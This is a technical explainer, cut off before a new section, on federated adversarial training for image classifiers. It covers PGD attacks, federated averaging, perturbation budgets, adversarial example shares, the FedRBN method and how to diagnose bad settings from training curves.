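# Adversarial training under federated averaging: sensitivity to hyperparameters and the robustness gap with centralised training

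## Adversarial training, federated averaging and the settings they bring together

Federated adversarial training trains a classifier, usually an image classifier, to give correct answers even when somebody tampers with its inputs, while the training data stay with the people or institutions that hold them. It combines two older techniques. Adversarial training includes tampered inputs in a model's training to make the model resistant to them. Federated averaging trains one shared model across many data holders without collecting their data in one place. In *FAT*, Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues (2020) published what they believed to be the first study of the combination. On a dataset built for federated learning, they reported robustness comparable to centralised training and high sensitivity to several settings.

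### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a fixed limit, so that a model misclassifies it. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a small network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and it classified 99.2% of the test images correctly. A simple one-step attack on those images reduced its accuracy to 6.4%.

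The fixed limit is the perturbation budget, written ε. In most work on images, it is the largest change allowed to any one pixel (the ℓ∞ norm). Pixels usually take brightness levels from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets an attacker move every pixel up or down by as much as eight levels. Experiments on handwritten digits typically allow 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is nearly ten times as much, but budgets for different datasets can't be compared by their numbers alone.

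Clean accuracy is accuracy on unmodified test inputs, and robust accuracy is accuracy on test inputs under a specified attack and budget. Robust accuracy depends on the attack and the budget, so both should be reported with it. Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and it reached 87.3% clean accuracy. At a budget of eight levels, its robust accuracy was 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under a seven-step attack and 45.8% under a twenty-step attack.

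Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as one optimisation problem with another nested inside it:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, x for an image, y for its correct label and δ for the change to the image. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The inner maximisation is the attacker's search for the permitted change that raises the loss most, and the outer minimisation is the trainer's search for weights that keep the loss low even under that change. If the loss is small at the true worst δ for an image, no permitted change to that image fools the model, whatever method the attacker uses to look for one.

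Nobody can find the exact worst change for a neural network of useful size, so training relies on an approximation. The usual method finds a strong adversarial example for each image and then updates the weights as though that example were ordinary training data. Danskin's theorem justifies this method when the function is smooth and the maximiser is exact. Neither condition holds for standard networks, as Mądry and colleagues acknowledged. They relied instead on the observation that the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training.

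### Projected gradient descent, step by step

The standard approximation to the inner problem is projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that raises the loss despite its name. It runs as follows.

1. Start from the clean image plus a random change within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, that is, for each pixel, whether brightening or darkening it would raise the loss.
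3. Move every pixel by a fixed step size α in the direction that raises the loss. Only the sign of the gradient counts, not its magnitude.
4. Project: pull any pixel that has left the permitted range back to the edge of that range.

Steps 2 to 4 then repeat a set number of times. In symbols, with j counting the repetitions:

xʲ⁺¹ = Π( xʲ + α · sign ∇ₓL(θ, xʲ, y) )

where Π is the projection back into the region within ε of the clean image.

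In a toy example, an "image" has two pixels with brightness 100 and 60, and a classifier gives the correct label whenever the score 2 × (first pixel) − (second pixel) − 130 is above zero. The clean score is 200 − 60 − 130 = 10, so the classifier labels the clean image correctly. The attacker has a budget of 8 brightness levels per pixel and takes ten steps of size 2, which are common values for CIFAR-10. The first pixel can therefore range from 92 to 108 and the second from 52 to 68. Raising the loss means lowering the score, so each step darkens the first pixel and brightens the second.

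| Step | Pixels after the move | Pixels after projection | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | 103, 55 | 103, 55 | 21 |
| 1 | 101, 57 | 101, 57 | 15 |
| 2 | 99, 59 | 99, 59 | 9 |
| 3 | 97, 61 | 97, 61 | 3 |
| 4 | 95, 63 | 95, 63 | −3 |
| 5 | 93, 65 | 93, 65 | −9 |
| 6 | 91, 67 | 92, 67 | −13 |
| 7 | 90, 69 | 92, 68 | −14 |
| 8 to 10 | 90, 70 | 92, 68 | −14 |

The classifier is wrong from step 4 onwards, and the attack reaches the corner of the permitted region at step 7 and stays there. The random start fell on the wrong side, but the attack could still cross the region because ten steps of 2 levels cover 20 levels and the region is only 16 wide. Too few steps, or steps that are too short, would leave part of the region out of reach.

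In this example, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the one-step attack mentioned above, would have reached the same corner with a single step of 8 levels from the clean image, because the score is linear. A real network is nonlinear, so the gradient changes direction along the way and a single step can miss the worst point. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained against FGSM at large budgets overfitted to its narrow set of examples and had no robustness to PGD. When they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images, the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They took this as evidence, though not proof, that an attack using only gradients would rarely find an example with a much higher loss.

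In adversarial training, the trainer runs PGD on each batch of images against the model's current weights, then updates the weights using the resulting batch. Mądry and colleagues replaced every image in the batch with an adversarial example, while Zizzo and colleagues replaced only some and left the rest clean. The adversarial share, r, is the fraction of images in the batch that are adversarial.

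### Federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced federated learning at Google with phones in mind. A phone holds photographs and typed text that would be useful for training but that its owner may not want to upload. In their scheme the data stay on the devices, called clients, and a central server coordinates the training. Their algorithm, federated averaging or FedAvg, proceeds in communication rounds. In each round the server sends the current model to a random selection of clients, each client trains it for a while on its own data, and the server averages the models that come back:

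wₜ₊₁ = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · wₖ

The sum runs over the participating clients. Client k returns the weights wₖ and has nₖ training examples, and n is the total number of examples across those clients. If one client holds 600 images and returns a value of 0.40 for some weight, while another holds 200 images and returns 0.80, the new value is (600 × 0.40 + 200 × 0.80) / 800 = 0.50.

In each round, a client makes E passes, called local epochs, over its own data in batches of size B. A client with nₖ examples therefore takes E × nₖ / B local steps, each of them one weight update, before the server averages the clients' models. With 600 images, five epochs and batches of ten, that is 300 updates.

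Averaging the weights of neural networks doesn't generally produce a working network. McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit classifiers that had started from different random weights and got a bad model. When both started from the same weights, the average had a lower loss on the full training set than either classifier. FedAvg therefore starts every round from a common model. Shah, Dube and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial training in communication constrained federated learning*, repeated the check with two clients that trained adversarially on CIFAR-10. The average again had a lower loss than either client's model, on both clean and adversarial images.

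Wang, Charles and colleagues (2021), in *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization*, describe a more general form of FedAvg in which the server multiplies the clients' average change by a server learning rate before applying it. The original FedAvg fixes this rate at 1, so the server applies the average change unscaled. They also distinguish two kinds of federation. In cross-device federation, the clients are phones, possibly millions of them, and typically less than 1% are available at any moment. In cross-silo federation, the clients are organisations such as hospitals or banks, numbering from two to a few hundred, and all of them can usually take part in every round.

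Client datasets are IID (independent and identically distributed) when they are all random draws from the same distribution, and non-IID otherwise. Real client data are usually non-IID, since one person's photographs are not a random sample of everyone's. Researchers mostly simulate non-IID data. McMahan and colleagues sorted MNIST by digit and divided it so that most clients held only two digits. Shah and colleagues gave each client most of the images in a few classes and a small percentage of the images in every other class. With five clients on CIFAR-10, each client got 92% of the images in two classes and 2% of the images in each of the other eight.

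### The combined algorithm

To put the two techniques together, each client runs adversarial training where it would otherwise run ordinary training. Nothing changes on the server.

```
Server: choose initial weights w
for each of R rounds:
    pick m clients at random and send them w
    each picked client k, in parallel:
        v = w
        repeat for E local epochs:
            for each batch of B local examples:
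                for a share r of the examples (x, y) in the batch:
                    x' = x + random change within [-ε, ε]
                    repeat J times:
                        x' = x' + α · sign(gradient of L(v, x', y) in x')
                        pull x' back to within ε of x
                    replace x by x'
                v = v - η · (gradient of the batch loss in v)
        send the change (v - w) and the example count n_k to the server
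    w = w + η_s · (average of the changes, weighted by n_k)
```

In principle, federated adversarial training has the same objective as centralised adversarial training. Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2023) explain why in *Combating Exacerbated Heterogeneity for Robust Models in Federated Learning*. The worst-case change to one image does not depend on any other image, so the total adversarial loss splits exactly into a weighted sum of the clients' own losses. If every client computed one gradient on all its data and the server averaged those gradients, the update would be the same as a central trainer's.

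The equivalence no longer holds from the second local step. By then each client has its own weights v and generates attacks against those weights rather than the shared model. When clients hold different data, their models diverge (client drift), and so do the adversarial examples they train on. The MNIST experiments of Zizzo and colleagues stayed close to the case where the equivalence holds, with 51 clients that each trained on a single batch of 64 images before the server averaged their weights.

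### Tampered inputs and malicious clients

"Robust" has two meanings in federated learning, and papers do not always distinguish them. The attacks described so far happen at test time, when someone feeds an altered input to a model whose training was not tampered with. A malicious client instead takes part in training and corrupts the model that way. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) surveys the ways of doing this, including flipping the labels of training images and sending manipulated updates to the server. It also lists end users of the deployed model as possible adversaries, since they have access to the final product.

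It is safer to separate the two threats by what the attacker alters, the input or the training, than by who the attacker is. Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness*, adopt an earlier classification that separates insiders (the server and the clients) from outsiders, and they place test-time attacks with the outsiders. But an insider can also attack at test time. *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) considers an adversary who crafts altered inputs using a local model as a stand-in for the shared one.

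Adversarial training assumes honest clients and prepares the model for altered inputs. To defend against malicious clients, the server can replace the plain average with a rule that discards suspicious updates, but such a rule does not by itself protect against altered inputs. Zizzo and colleagues tested both threats together. One of the rules they used, Krum, keeps only the update closest to its neighbours. With 24 of the 51 clients malicious, the resulting MNIST model appeared to have a robust accuracy of 82% under standard PGD, but had only 0.3% under an attack adjusted to get around the malicious clients' manipulation.

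### The settings and who controls them

The pseudocode leaves ten values unspecified, and the table lists researchers' typical choices. EMNIST extends MNIST to handwritten letters, FE-MNIST divides EMNIST by user for federated experiments, and Fashion-MNIST replaces the digits with items of clothing. SGD (stochastic gradient descent) and Adam are the usual rules for turning a gradient into a weight update. Adam adapts the step for each weight, and momentum carries part of the previous update into the next.

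| Setting | Typical published values | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation budget, ε | 8/255 on CIFAR-10; 0.3 on MNIST, EMNIST and FE-MNIST; 0.15 on Fashion-MNIST | Server; client applies it |
| PGD steps, J | 10 on CIFAR-10 and EMNIST; 15 on Fashion-MNIST; 40 on MNIST | Server; client applies it |
| PGD step size, α | 2/255 on CIFAR-10; 0.01 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST; 0.05 on EMNIST | Server; client applies it |
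| Adversarial share, r | 1 in Shah and colleagues; 0.5, or 0.1 followed by 0.8, in Zizzo and colleagues | Server; client applies it |
| Local epochs, E | One batch or one epoch in Zizzo and colleagues; 1 to 50 epochs in Shah and colleagues; 1 (IID) or 3 (non-IID) in *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning* | Server; client applies it |
| Client learning rate, η | 0.01 with SGD and momentum 0.9 on CIFAR-10; 0.004 with SGD on FE-MNIST; 0.0001 with Adam on EMNIST | Server; client applies it |
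| Batch size, B | 10, 32 or 64 | Server; client applies it |
| Clients per round, m | All of 2, 5 or 10 in Shah and colleagues; all of 51, or 3 out of 3,500, in Zizzo and colleagues | Server, from those available |
| Server learning rate, η_s | 1 | Server |
| Rounds, R | 20 to 1,400 in Shah and colleagues; 2,500 on FE-MNIST in Zizzo and colleagues | Server |

The last column describes a deployment, whereas almost all published results come from simulations, in which one researcher sets everything. Zizzo and colleagues have the clients agree on a common training protocol. The natural way to do this in practice is for whoever runs the server to propose the values and for the clients to follow them. But the first seven settings take effect on machines that the server does not control. A client with weak hardware could cut its PGD from ten steps to three, and the server would receive only another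 set of weights. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work on federations in which only some clients have the resources for adversarial training.

Nobody seems to have varied the server learning rate in the experiments in the table. Zizzo et al., Shah et al. and Zhu et al. all describe plain averaging, which is equivalent to a rate of 1. Most of the experiments resemble the cross-silo case, with a few dozen clients at most, all taking part in every round. The exception is the FE-MNIST experiment, which uses three of 3,500 clients per round.

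### What it costs

For each image, ordinary training runs one forward pass through the network to compute the output and one backward pass to compute the gradient. Each PGD step adds another forward and backward pass, so a client that uses ten steps does about eleven times the computation of ordinary training.

When the adversarial share r is below 1, the multiple is r × J + 1, where J is the number of attack steps. If half of each batch is adversarial, the multiple is 6 with ten steps and 21 with the forty steps usual on MNIST. The later rounds of the FE-MNIST experiment use a share of 0.8 and forty steps, which gives 33. Traffic between client and server in each round does not change, because the adversarial examples never leave the client and the model is no larger.

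This elevenfold increase in computation matters more in a federation than in a data centre. McMahan and colleagues designed FedAvg on the premise that computation on a phone is a negligible burden compared with communication, so clients can do a lot of it between rounds. That premise is less secure when computation grows elevenfold, and adversarial training can also need more rounds. In one experiment by Shah and colleagues, with five clients and non-IID CIFAR-10 data, ordinary training converged within 300 rounds and adversarial training took about 800. At one local epoch per round and roughly 10,000 images per client, each client makes 3 million image passes in ordinary training and 88 million in adversarial training, a factor of 29.

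That is what one training run requires with one choice of settings. Three candidate values for each of the ten settings would make 59,049 combinations, and the people choosing among them cannot look at the data. So it matters a great deal whether any sensible values will give a robust model, or whether a wrong share or one local epoch too many can ruin it. It also matters whether federated training with well-chosen settings can match adversarial training on the pooled data. The robustness gap is the robust accuracy of the centralised model minus that of the federated one, in percentage points, under the same attack.

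## Choosing the perturbation budget and the share of adversarial examples

The threat determines the test budget. If an attacker can change every pixel by up to eight brightness levels without anyone noticing, the test has to use 8/255, whatever budget was used in training. The trainer is free to choose the training budget, the strength of the PGD attack that generates the training examples, and the adversarial share. Most published experiments use the same conventional budget for training and testing. That is good enough for comparing algorithms, but a group of hospitals with X-ray images has no such convention and must work out what an attacker could change.

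Training at a generous budget, to be on the safe side, is tempting but expensive.

### What a larger budget costs

A linear classifier shows the cost exactly, because its worst-case input has a simple formula. The classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results and chooses between two classes by the sign of the total. The margin is that total, with its sign reversed for images of the negative class, so a positive margin means a correct answer. An attacker does the most damage by moving every pixel by the full ε against the sign of its weight. A pixel with weight wⱼ then takes ε|wⱼ| off the margin. All the pixels together take off ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is the ℓ1 norm of w:

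worst-case margin = clean margin − ε · ‖w‖₁

Take three pixels with weights w = (1, −2, 0.5), whose ℓ1 norm is 3.5, and an image of the positive class.

| ε | Worst permitted image | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.9, 0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | (0.8, 0.4, 0.3) | 0.15 |
| 0.15 | (0.75, 0.45, 0.25) | −0.025 |

The answer flips once ε exceeds 0.5 / 3.5, or about 0.143. Real images have many more pixels, so small changes add up. With the 784 pixels of an MNIST image and weights of only 0.01 each, the ℓ1 norm is 7.84, and a budget of 0.3 reduces every margin by 2.35.

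Adversarial training keeps a classifier's worst-case margins positive by making it use less of the information in each image. Suppose a pixel is on average m brighter than its overall mean in one class and m darker in the other. A positive weight w on that pixel adds wm to the average clean margin but only w(m − ε) to the average worst-case margin. If ε is larger than m, the weight reduces the worst-case margin, and training pushes it towards zero even though the pixel helps to classify clean images. As ε increases, training discards more of these pixels and clean accuracy falls. Setting ε higher than the threat requires therefore lowers clean accuracy in exchange for unnecessary protection.

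### Making the attack match the budget

The training budget ε is only nominal if PGD can't reach its edge. The number of steps times the step size, J × α, has to be at least ε when PGD starts from the clean image, and up to 2ε when it starts from a random point. On Fashion-MNIST, Zizzo and colleagues used 15 steps of 0.01 with a budget of 0.15, which is exactly enough from the clean image. From a random start, about half of the mid-grey pixels would stop short of the edge, even if the gradient pointed the same way throughout.

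Raising ε without changing the number of steps J or the step size α can mean training against less than the new budget. Setting α to a fixed fraction of ε avoids this problem. With α = ε/4, for example, ten steps have a total length of 2.5ε, whatever the value of ε. Adding steps makes the search for adversarial examples more thorough but increases the client's computation.

### How the budget interacts with differences between clients

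In a federation, the budget also affects how well the clients' updates agree. Suppose the pixel in the earlier example has m = 0.2 at one client and m = 0.1 at another. Without attacks, both clients raise its weight. With a budget of 0.15, the first client still raises the weight, by an amount proportional to 0.05, and the second lowers it by the same amount. The difference between the two updates is proportional to 0.1 in both cases, but with attacks the updates cancel when the server averages them.

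Ding, An and colleagues (2024), in *How Does the Smoothness Approximation Method Facilitate Generalization for Federated Adversarial Learning?*, put a general limit on such disagreement. Their Lemma 1 is:

‖∇Rᵢ(θ) − ∇R(θ)‖ ≤ (2ρL_z + 6L) · Dᵢ

Rᵢ(θ) is the expected adversarial loss of a model with weights θ on client i's data distribution, and R(θ) is the mean of these losses over all clients. The left side is therefore the distance between client i's gradient and the gradient for the whole federation. The symbols on the right are defined below.

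- ρ is the perturbation budget, written ε elsewhere.
- L_z limits how fast the gradient changes with the input. If the input moves by a distance d, the gradient changes by at most L_z × d.
- L limits how fast the loss changes with the weights, so no gradient can be longer than L.
- Dᵢ measures how much the data distributions differ. It is the largest of three distances: between client i's clean and adversarial data, between client i's clean data and the federation's, and between the federation's clean and adversarial data.

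Each of these distances is a total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap.

The proof goes from the client's adversarial data to its clean data, then to the federation's clean data, and then to the federation's adversarial data. Each step adds at most 2L times the distance, which gives the factor of 6L. The step between the two clean distributions adds a further 2ρL_z because the attack shifts the inputs at both ends.

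With invented values of L = 1, L_z = 2 and Dᵢ = 0.2, the right side is 1.2 at a perturbation budget of 0, 1.28 at 0.1 and 1.44 at 0.3. The bound on disagreement rises by 20% over that range, and would rise more if Dᵢ also grew with the budget.

The upper bound on the disagreement can rise without the disagreement itself growing. In the two-client example, the disagreement stayed at 0.1. The lemma therefore does not support Ding and colleagues' conclusion that stronger attacks will make the clients more heterogeneous.

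The lemma's upper bound is also often too high to be informative. No gradient is longer than L, so two gradients can differ by at most 2L, and the lemma improves on that only when Dᵢ is below one third. In the five-client CIFAR-10 split that Shah and colleagues used, 92% of a client's images come from two classes, and the distance between its clean data and the federation's is already 0.72. With L = 1, the lemma's bound is then at least 4.32, although the difference cannot exceed 2.

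Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges (2022) provide more direct evidence in *Federated Adversarial Training with Transformers*. They trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, on CIFAR-10 with five clients. In every round, they compared the direction of each client's final layer with that of the shared model. In the early rounds, the clients differed more from one another under adversarial training than under ordinary training, especially when their data were most skewed. These differences had mostly disappeared after about ten rounds.

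They attribute the early differences to a feedback loop in which attacks on a client's own model reinforce its bias towards the classes the client holds. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect. The adversarial runs used a learning rate of 0.1 and the ordinary runs used 0.03, and a larger learning rate would by itself make the clients' models diverge more.

### Larger budgets and unseen data

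A model can withstand attacks on its training images and still fail on new ones. The generalisation gap is robust accuracy on the training data minus robust accuracy on the test data. It differs from the robustness gap between centralised and federated training. A small generalisation gap doesn't necessarily mean the model is robust, since a model that has learned nothing has no gap either.

Ding and colleagues derived bounds on the corresponding difference in loss, between the adversarial loss on a client's whole distribution and the loss on its training examples. For the version closest to the basic algorithm, in which clients simply follow the gradient of the worst-case loss, the bound is of the order of

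ρ · T log T + T √(Δ log T) / (m · n_min) + (ρ + 1) · D_max · T log T / (m · n_min)

T is the number of rounds, m is the number of clients and n_min is the size of the smallest client dataset. D_max is the largest Dᵢ, and Δ is the starting loss minus the lowest achievable loss. "Of the order of" means the formula leaves out constant factors.

The first of the bound's three terms grows in proportion to the budget and, unlike the other two, does not shrink as the federation gains clients or data. Ignoring constants, this term is about 14 for 40 clients with at least 1,000 images each, 100 rounds, a budget of 0.03 and D_max = 0.7. The third term, which contains the differences between clients, is about 0.008. The bound therefore links a larger budget to worse generalisation mainly through a term that does not depend on how the clients differ.

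Ding and colleagues also analysed two modified versions. In one, each client adds random noise to its weights and averages the gradient over several noisy copies, which removes the budget from the leading term. In the other, the network has one very wide hidden layer, and the term for client differences grows with ρ² times the square root of the width. The noisy version had the smallest generalisation gap in their experiments. But the client must compute another gradient for each copy, and Ding and colleagues recommend no more than five copies. Their bounds are also lower for a variant in which the server gives less weight to clients with a high adversarial loss.

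To test the effect of the budget, they trained a small convolutional network with 40 clients on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers photographed from the street. Each client received 22% of the images in its own group of classes and 2% of those in every other group. The clients trained for three local epochs per round at a learning rate of 0.01, using ten PGD steps, each a quarter of the budget. The generalisation gap increased with ρ and with more skewed client data, and decreased with more clients.

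Ding and colleagues attribute the increase with ρ to greater heterogeneity among the clients. The experiment can't establish that without a centralised run at the same budgets, because centralised adversarial training may show the same increase. The experiment also doesn't match the theory's assumptions, since the bound assumes a learning rate that shrinks from round to round and the clients kept theirs fixed.

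A simpler case suggests that much of the effect has nothing to do with heterogeneity. Hosseini, Cao and Sayed (2025), in *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training*, studied decentralised training, in which there is no server and each participant averages its weights with its neighbours after every step. If everyone is a neighbour of everyone else, this is the same as federated averaging with one local step and full participation. For convex losses, which have no separate valleys for training to get stuck in, they proved that the generalisation error is at most

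2 · L · η · T · (L_z · ε + L / n)

Here η is the learning rate, T is the number of steps and n is the total number of training examples. L and L_z limit the same rates of change as before. More data shrinks only the second term in the brackets. If L and L_z are both 1 and the perturbation budget is 0.1, the brackets contain 0.11 with 100 examples and still 0.101 with 1,000.

They checked the prediction using logistic regression with ten participants, each with ten examples of 200 features. The gap grew with the budget and with the number of steps, and the trends were almost the same in all four communication networks they tried, including one in which nobody communicated. All the participants drew their data from the same distribution, so a larger budget widened the gap even when participants did not differ and no averaging took place. However, participants who all averaged with one another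 had smaller gaps than isolated ones.

The formula doesn't apply directly to neural networks because their losses are not convex. Still, the SVHN experiment and the logistic regression show an effect in the same direction, and neither gives a reason to train above the required budget. The risk of exceeding it is greatest for federations whose client datasets are small or very different from each other.

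### The adversarial share

Zizzo and colleagues obtained robust models on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 with a 0.5 share of adversarial examples. Aldahdooh and colleagues also fixed the share at 0.5. Results on FE-MNIST provide the clearest evidence that this choice can determine whether training works at all.

Zizzo and colleagues ran an experiment on FE-MNIST, which has 62 classes of characters. The server selected three of the 3,500 users per round for 2,500 rounds, and each selected user trained for one epoch in batches of ten images. The perturbation budget was 0.3, with up to 40 PGD steps of 0.01. Training was unstable and failed to converge when the share of adversarial examples was 0.5 or 1.

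It worked when they began with a share of 0.1, one adversarial image in each batch of ten, and switched to a higher share after 200 rounds. They tried shares from 0.5 to 0.9 for the remaining 2,300 rounds.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary federated averaging | 82.61% | 0.0% |
| 0.1 for 200 rounds, then 0.5 | 74.81% | 27.68% |
| 0.1 for 200 rounds, then 0.8 | 72.28% | 33.69% |

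These were the lowest and highest robust accuracies in the range. Moving from 0.5 to 0.8 raised robust accuracy by six points and lowered clean accuracy by two and a half. Convergence was much slower when the switch came at round 400 instead of round 200.

In the linear classifier, a low share acts like a low budget in the early rounds, which may explain why it helps at the start. If a fraction r of each batch is adversarial, the average push on a positive weight is proportional to m − rε rather than m − ε, at least while all the margins are small and every image counts about equally. At a budget of 0.3, a share of 1 suppresses every pixel with m below 0.3, a share of 0.5 suppresses those below 0.15, and a share of 0.1 only those below 0.03.

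Zizzo and colleagues did not test this explanation, and it accounts for only half of the schedule. A linear classifier would lose the same weights again after the switch to 0.8, but a neural network can presumably use the first 200 rounds to build features that survive larger changes, and then keep them.

This dataset seems to be hard for any trainer at this budget, so federation isn't the main cause of the difficulty. When Zizzo and colleagues trained on the pooled FE-MNIST data, they had the same trouble at shares of 0.5 and 1 and again had to start at 0.1, even though they had replaced SGD with Adam. Testing settings takes more effort under federation, because the clients have to take part again in every attempt, whereas a central trainer can see a failure and restart within the hour.

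In federated training, the server also has to send the current value of r along with the model, because a client can't tell from its own history which stage the training has reached. With three of the 3,500 users training in each of 2,500 rounds, each user takes part about twice on average. At most 600 users can take part in the first 200 rounds, when the share of adversarial examples is low, so at least 2,900 never train at that share.

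The exact values of 200 rounds and 0.8 are less reliable than the general pattern because they come from one dataset, one learning rate and one perturbation budget, with no reported spread over repeated runs. A stronger test attack, with 100 steps and 40 random restarts, lowered the robust accuracy of all the FE-MNIST models by 10 to 20%, and Zizzo and colleagues had not found out why. Starting at a low share is a sensible first remedy when training fails to converge, but these results give no evidence that it is needed when training already converges at 0.5.

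### When only some clients can train adversarially

A server can set the share of adversarial examples to 0.8 and the budget to 8/255, but an old phone may be unable to run the attacks. Excluding such clients loses their data. In *Federated Robustness Propagation*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2021) asked whether clients that can run adversarial training could make the model robust for the others too.

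Their method, FedRBN, relies on batch normalisation. A batch normalisation layer keeps a running mean and variance of the values that pass through it and uses them to put those values on a common scale. Adversarial images look almost the same as clean ones but produce different means and variances inside the network.

1. Each client keeps its own means and variances, and the server averages only the other weights. Clients that train adversarially keep two sets, one for clean images and one for adversarial images.
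2. A client that can't run attacks has no adversarial set. The server estimates one for it by averaging the sets of the clients that do, with more weight on those whose clean statistics resemble its own.
3. That client freezes the borrowed set and passes each clean image through the network twice, once with its own clean set and once with the borrowed one. It trains on the average of the two losses.

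The extra pass doubles the client's computation. Seven-step PGD would multiply it by about eight.

Hong and colleagues tested the method on images of digits from five sources, such as handwriting and house numbers, with ten users per source. They used a budget of 8/255 and seven PGD steps of 2/255. Clients that trained adversarially weighted the clean and adversarial losses equally.

| Who trained adversarially | Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
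|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | FedRBN | 84.9% | 62.0% |
| A fifth of the users | FedRBN | 87.3% | 55.8% |
| A fifth of the users in three of the five sources | FedRBN | 86.2% | 56.1% |
| A fifth of the users in three of the five sources | Plain averaging | 85.6% | 44.9% |
| Everyone, with a cheaper approximate attack | Plain averaging | 63.6% | 47.1% |

The last three rows used similar amounts of computation. With six of the fifty users training adversarially, plain averaging reached a robust accuracy of 44.9%, and FedRBN added eleven points to that. Training every user with a weaker attack gave about the same robustness as plain averaging with six adversarially trained users, but clean accuracy was 22 points lower. When computation was limited, then, training a few users with full-strength attacks worked better than training all of them with weak ones.

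FedRBN also outperformed plain averaging under stronger attacks. Against AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks, robust accuracy was 48.3% with FedRBN and 32.9% with plain averaging. Without the third step, robust accuracy with a fifth of the users training adversarially fell from 55.8% to 51.0%. On DomainNet, a harder dataset of larger images in six styles, the borrowed statistics caused exploding gradients, and training failed until Hong and colleagues capped the gradient's length. Robust accuracy on DomainNet was 28.1% when a fifth of the users trained adversarially and 35.7% when all of them did.

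FedRBN requires the server to identify which clients can run attacks and to access each client's statistics separately, which may not be possible in a real federation. Aldahdooh and colleagues point out that separate access conflicts with secure aggregation, a family of protocols that reveal only the combined update to the server. The clients in these experiments differed in image style but not in their mix of classes, so the results don't cover the label skew that most other studies simulate. *FedProphet* (2024) addresses a related obstacle, clients with too little memory for adversarial training.

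### Different budgets for different clients

The experiments of Hong and colleagues in effect use two budgets, 8/255 for some clients and zero for the rest. A federation might also want intermediate values, because its members face different threats. For example, a bank that accepts photographs of cheques from the public is more exposed to attack than one that scans cheques at its own counters.

Zhu and colleagues describe attacks that differ in kind between clients as under-explored, and nobody seems to have published a test of training with a separate perturbation budget for each client. The algorithm allows separate budgets, since the total loss is still a sum of client losses, each with its own εₖ.

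The difficulty is that all clients receive the same model. In the linear classifier, the average push on a weight depends on the average budget, just as it depended on rε before. If one client trains at 0.3 and two clients of the same size train at 0, all three receive a model trained, in effect, at a budget of about 0.1. The first client gets less protection than it trained for, and the other two lose clean accuracy for protection they don't need. Separate budgets make more sense when part of the model stays with the client, as the batch normalisation statistics do in FedRBN.

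If all members must use the same model, the cautious choice is to train every capable client at the largest budget any member requires, and to test the model at each member's own budget. Training at a smaller budget gives only partial protection. When Hong and colleagues trained models at 8/255, plain averaging had a robust accuracy of 43.4% against attacks at 8/255 and 31.5% against attacks at 16/255.

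Clients can also end up with different budgets by accident. Many image pipelines divide pixel values by their standard deviation before training. If that deviation is 0.25 and a client applies a budget of 8/255 after the division, the budget in original pixel values is only 2/255. This client's update looks like any other, so the training protocol should define the budget in original pixel values and specify where in the pipeline the attack takes place.

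### Signs of a bad choice in the training curves

A server can't inspect the clients' images, but it can track clean and robust accuracy from round to round if some clients report them or it can measure them on a public test set. A poor choice of perturbation budget or share of adversarial examples tends to produce a recognisable pattern in how the two accuracies change over time.

If the share or the budget is too high at the start, neither accuracy curve rises much above chance. With 62 classes, chance is about 1.6%, and a model that assigns equal probability to every class has a loss of ln(62), or about 4.13. A loss that stays near that value or oscillates without falling is consistent with the failures on FE-MNIST. A learning rate that is too high can produce the same pattern. Restarting with a share of 0.1 and no other changes can distinguish the two causes. If clean accuracy then rises,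 the adversarial examples were keeping the untrained model from learning.

The opposite failure can be mistaken for success, because clean accuracy rises quickly and ends close to that of ordinary training while robust accuracy stays low. One of the transformers that Aldahdooh and colleagues trained, with IID data, a share of 0.5 and a budget of 8/255, reached 97.8% clean accuracy, compared with 98.1% after ordinary training, but only 11.1% robust accuracy. With the same share and budget, a different transformer fell from 97.9% to 83.5% in clean accuracy but reached 36.9% in robust accuracy. When adversarial training barely lowers clean accuracy, the model has probably learned mostly from the clean half of each batch. A higher share is the obvious thing to try, although the difference in this case came from the architecture.

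If the server measures robust accuracy with the same weak PGD attack that the clients use in training, the curves don't show that the attack is weak. The weakness appears only when someone attacks a saved model with more steps. This test is worth running once early on, before the clients train for thousands of rounds on examples that don't reach the edge of the perturbation budget.

When the perturbation budget ε is too large for the available data, robust accuracy later in training keeps rising on the training images but levels off or falls on test images. Too many rounds have the same effect, as the factor T in both generalisation bounds would suggest, so the remedy may be to stop sooner rather than lower ε. If ε is larger than the threat requires, lowering it is the first step.

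With few clients per round, these patterns are hard to see in any single round. On FE-MNIST, the training loss in one round reflects the handwriting of three people out of 3,500, so a moving average over some tens of rounds is more informative. An average over clients can also hide unequal protection. Zizzo and colleagues found that FE-MNIST users with lower clean accuracy tended to have lower robust accuracy too.

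## Choosing how long clients train between averages

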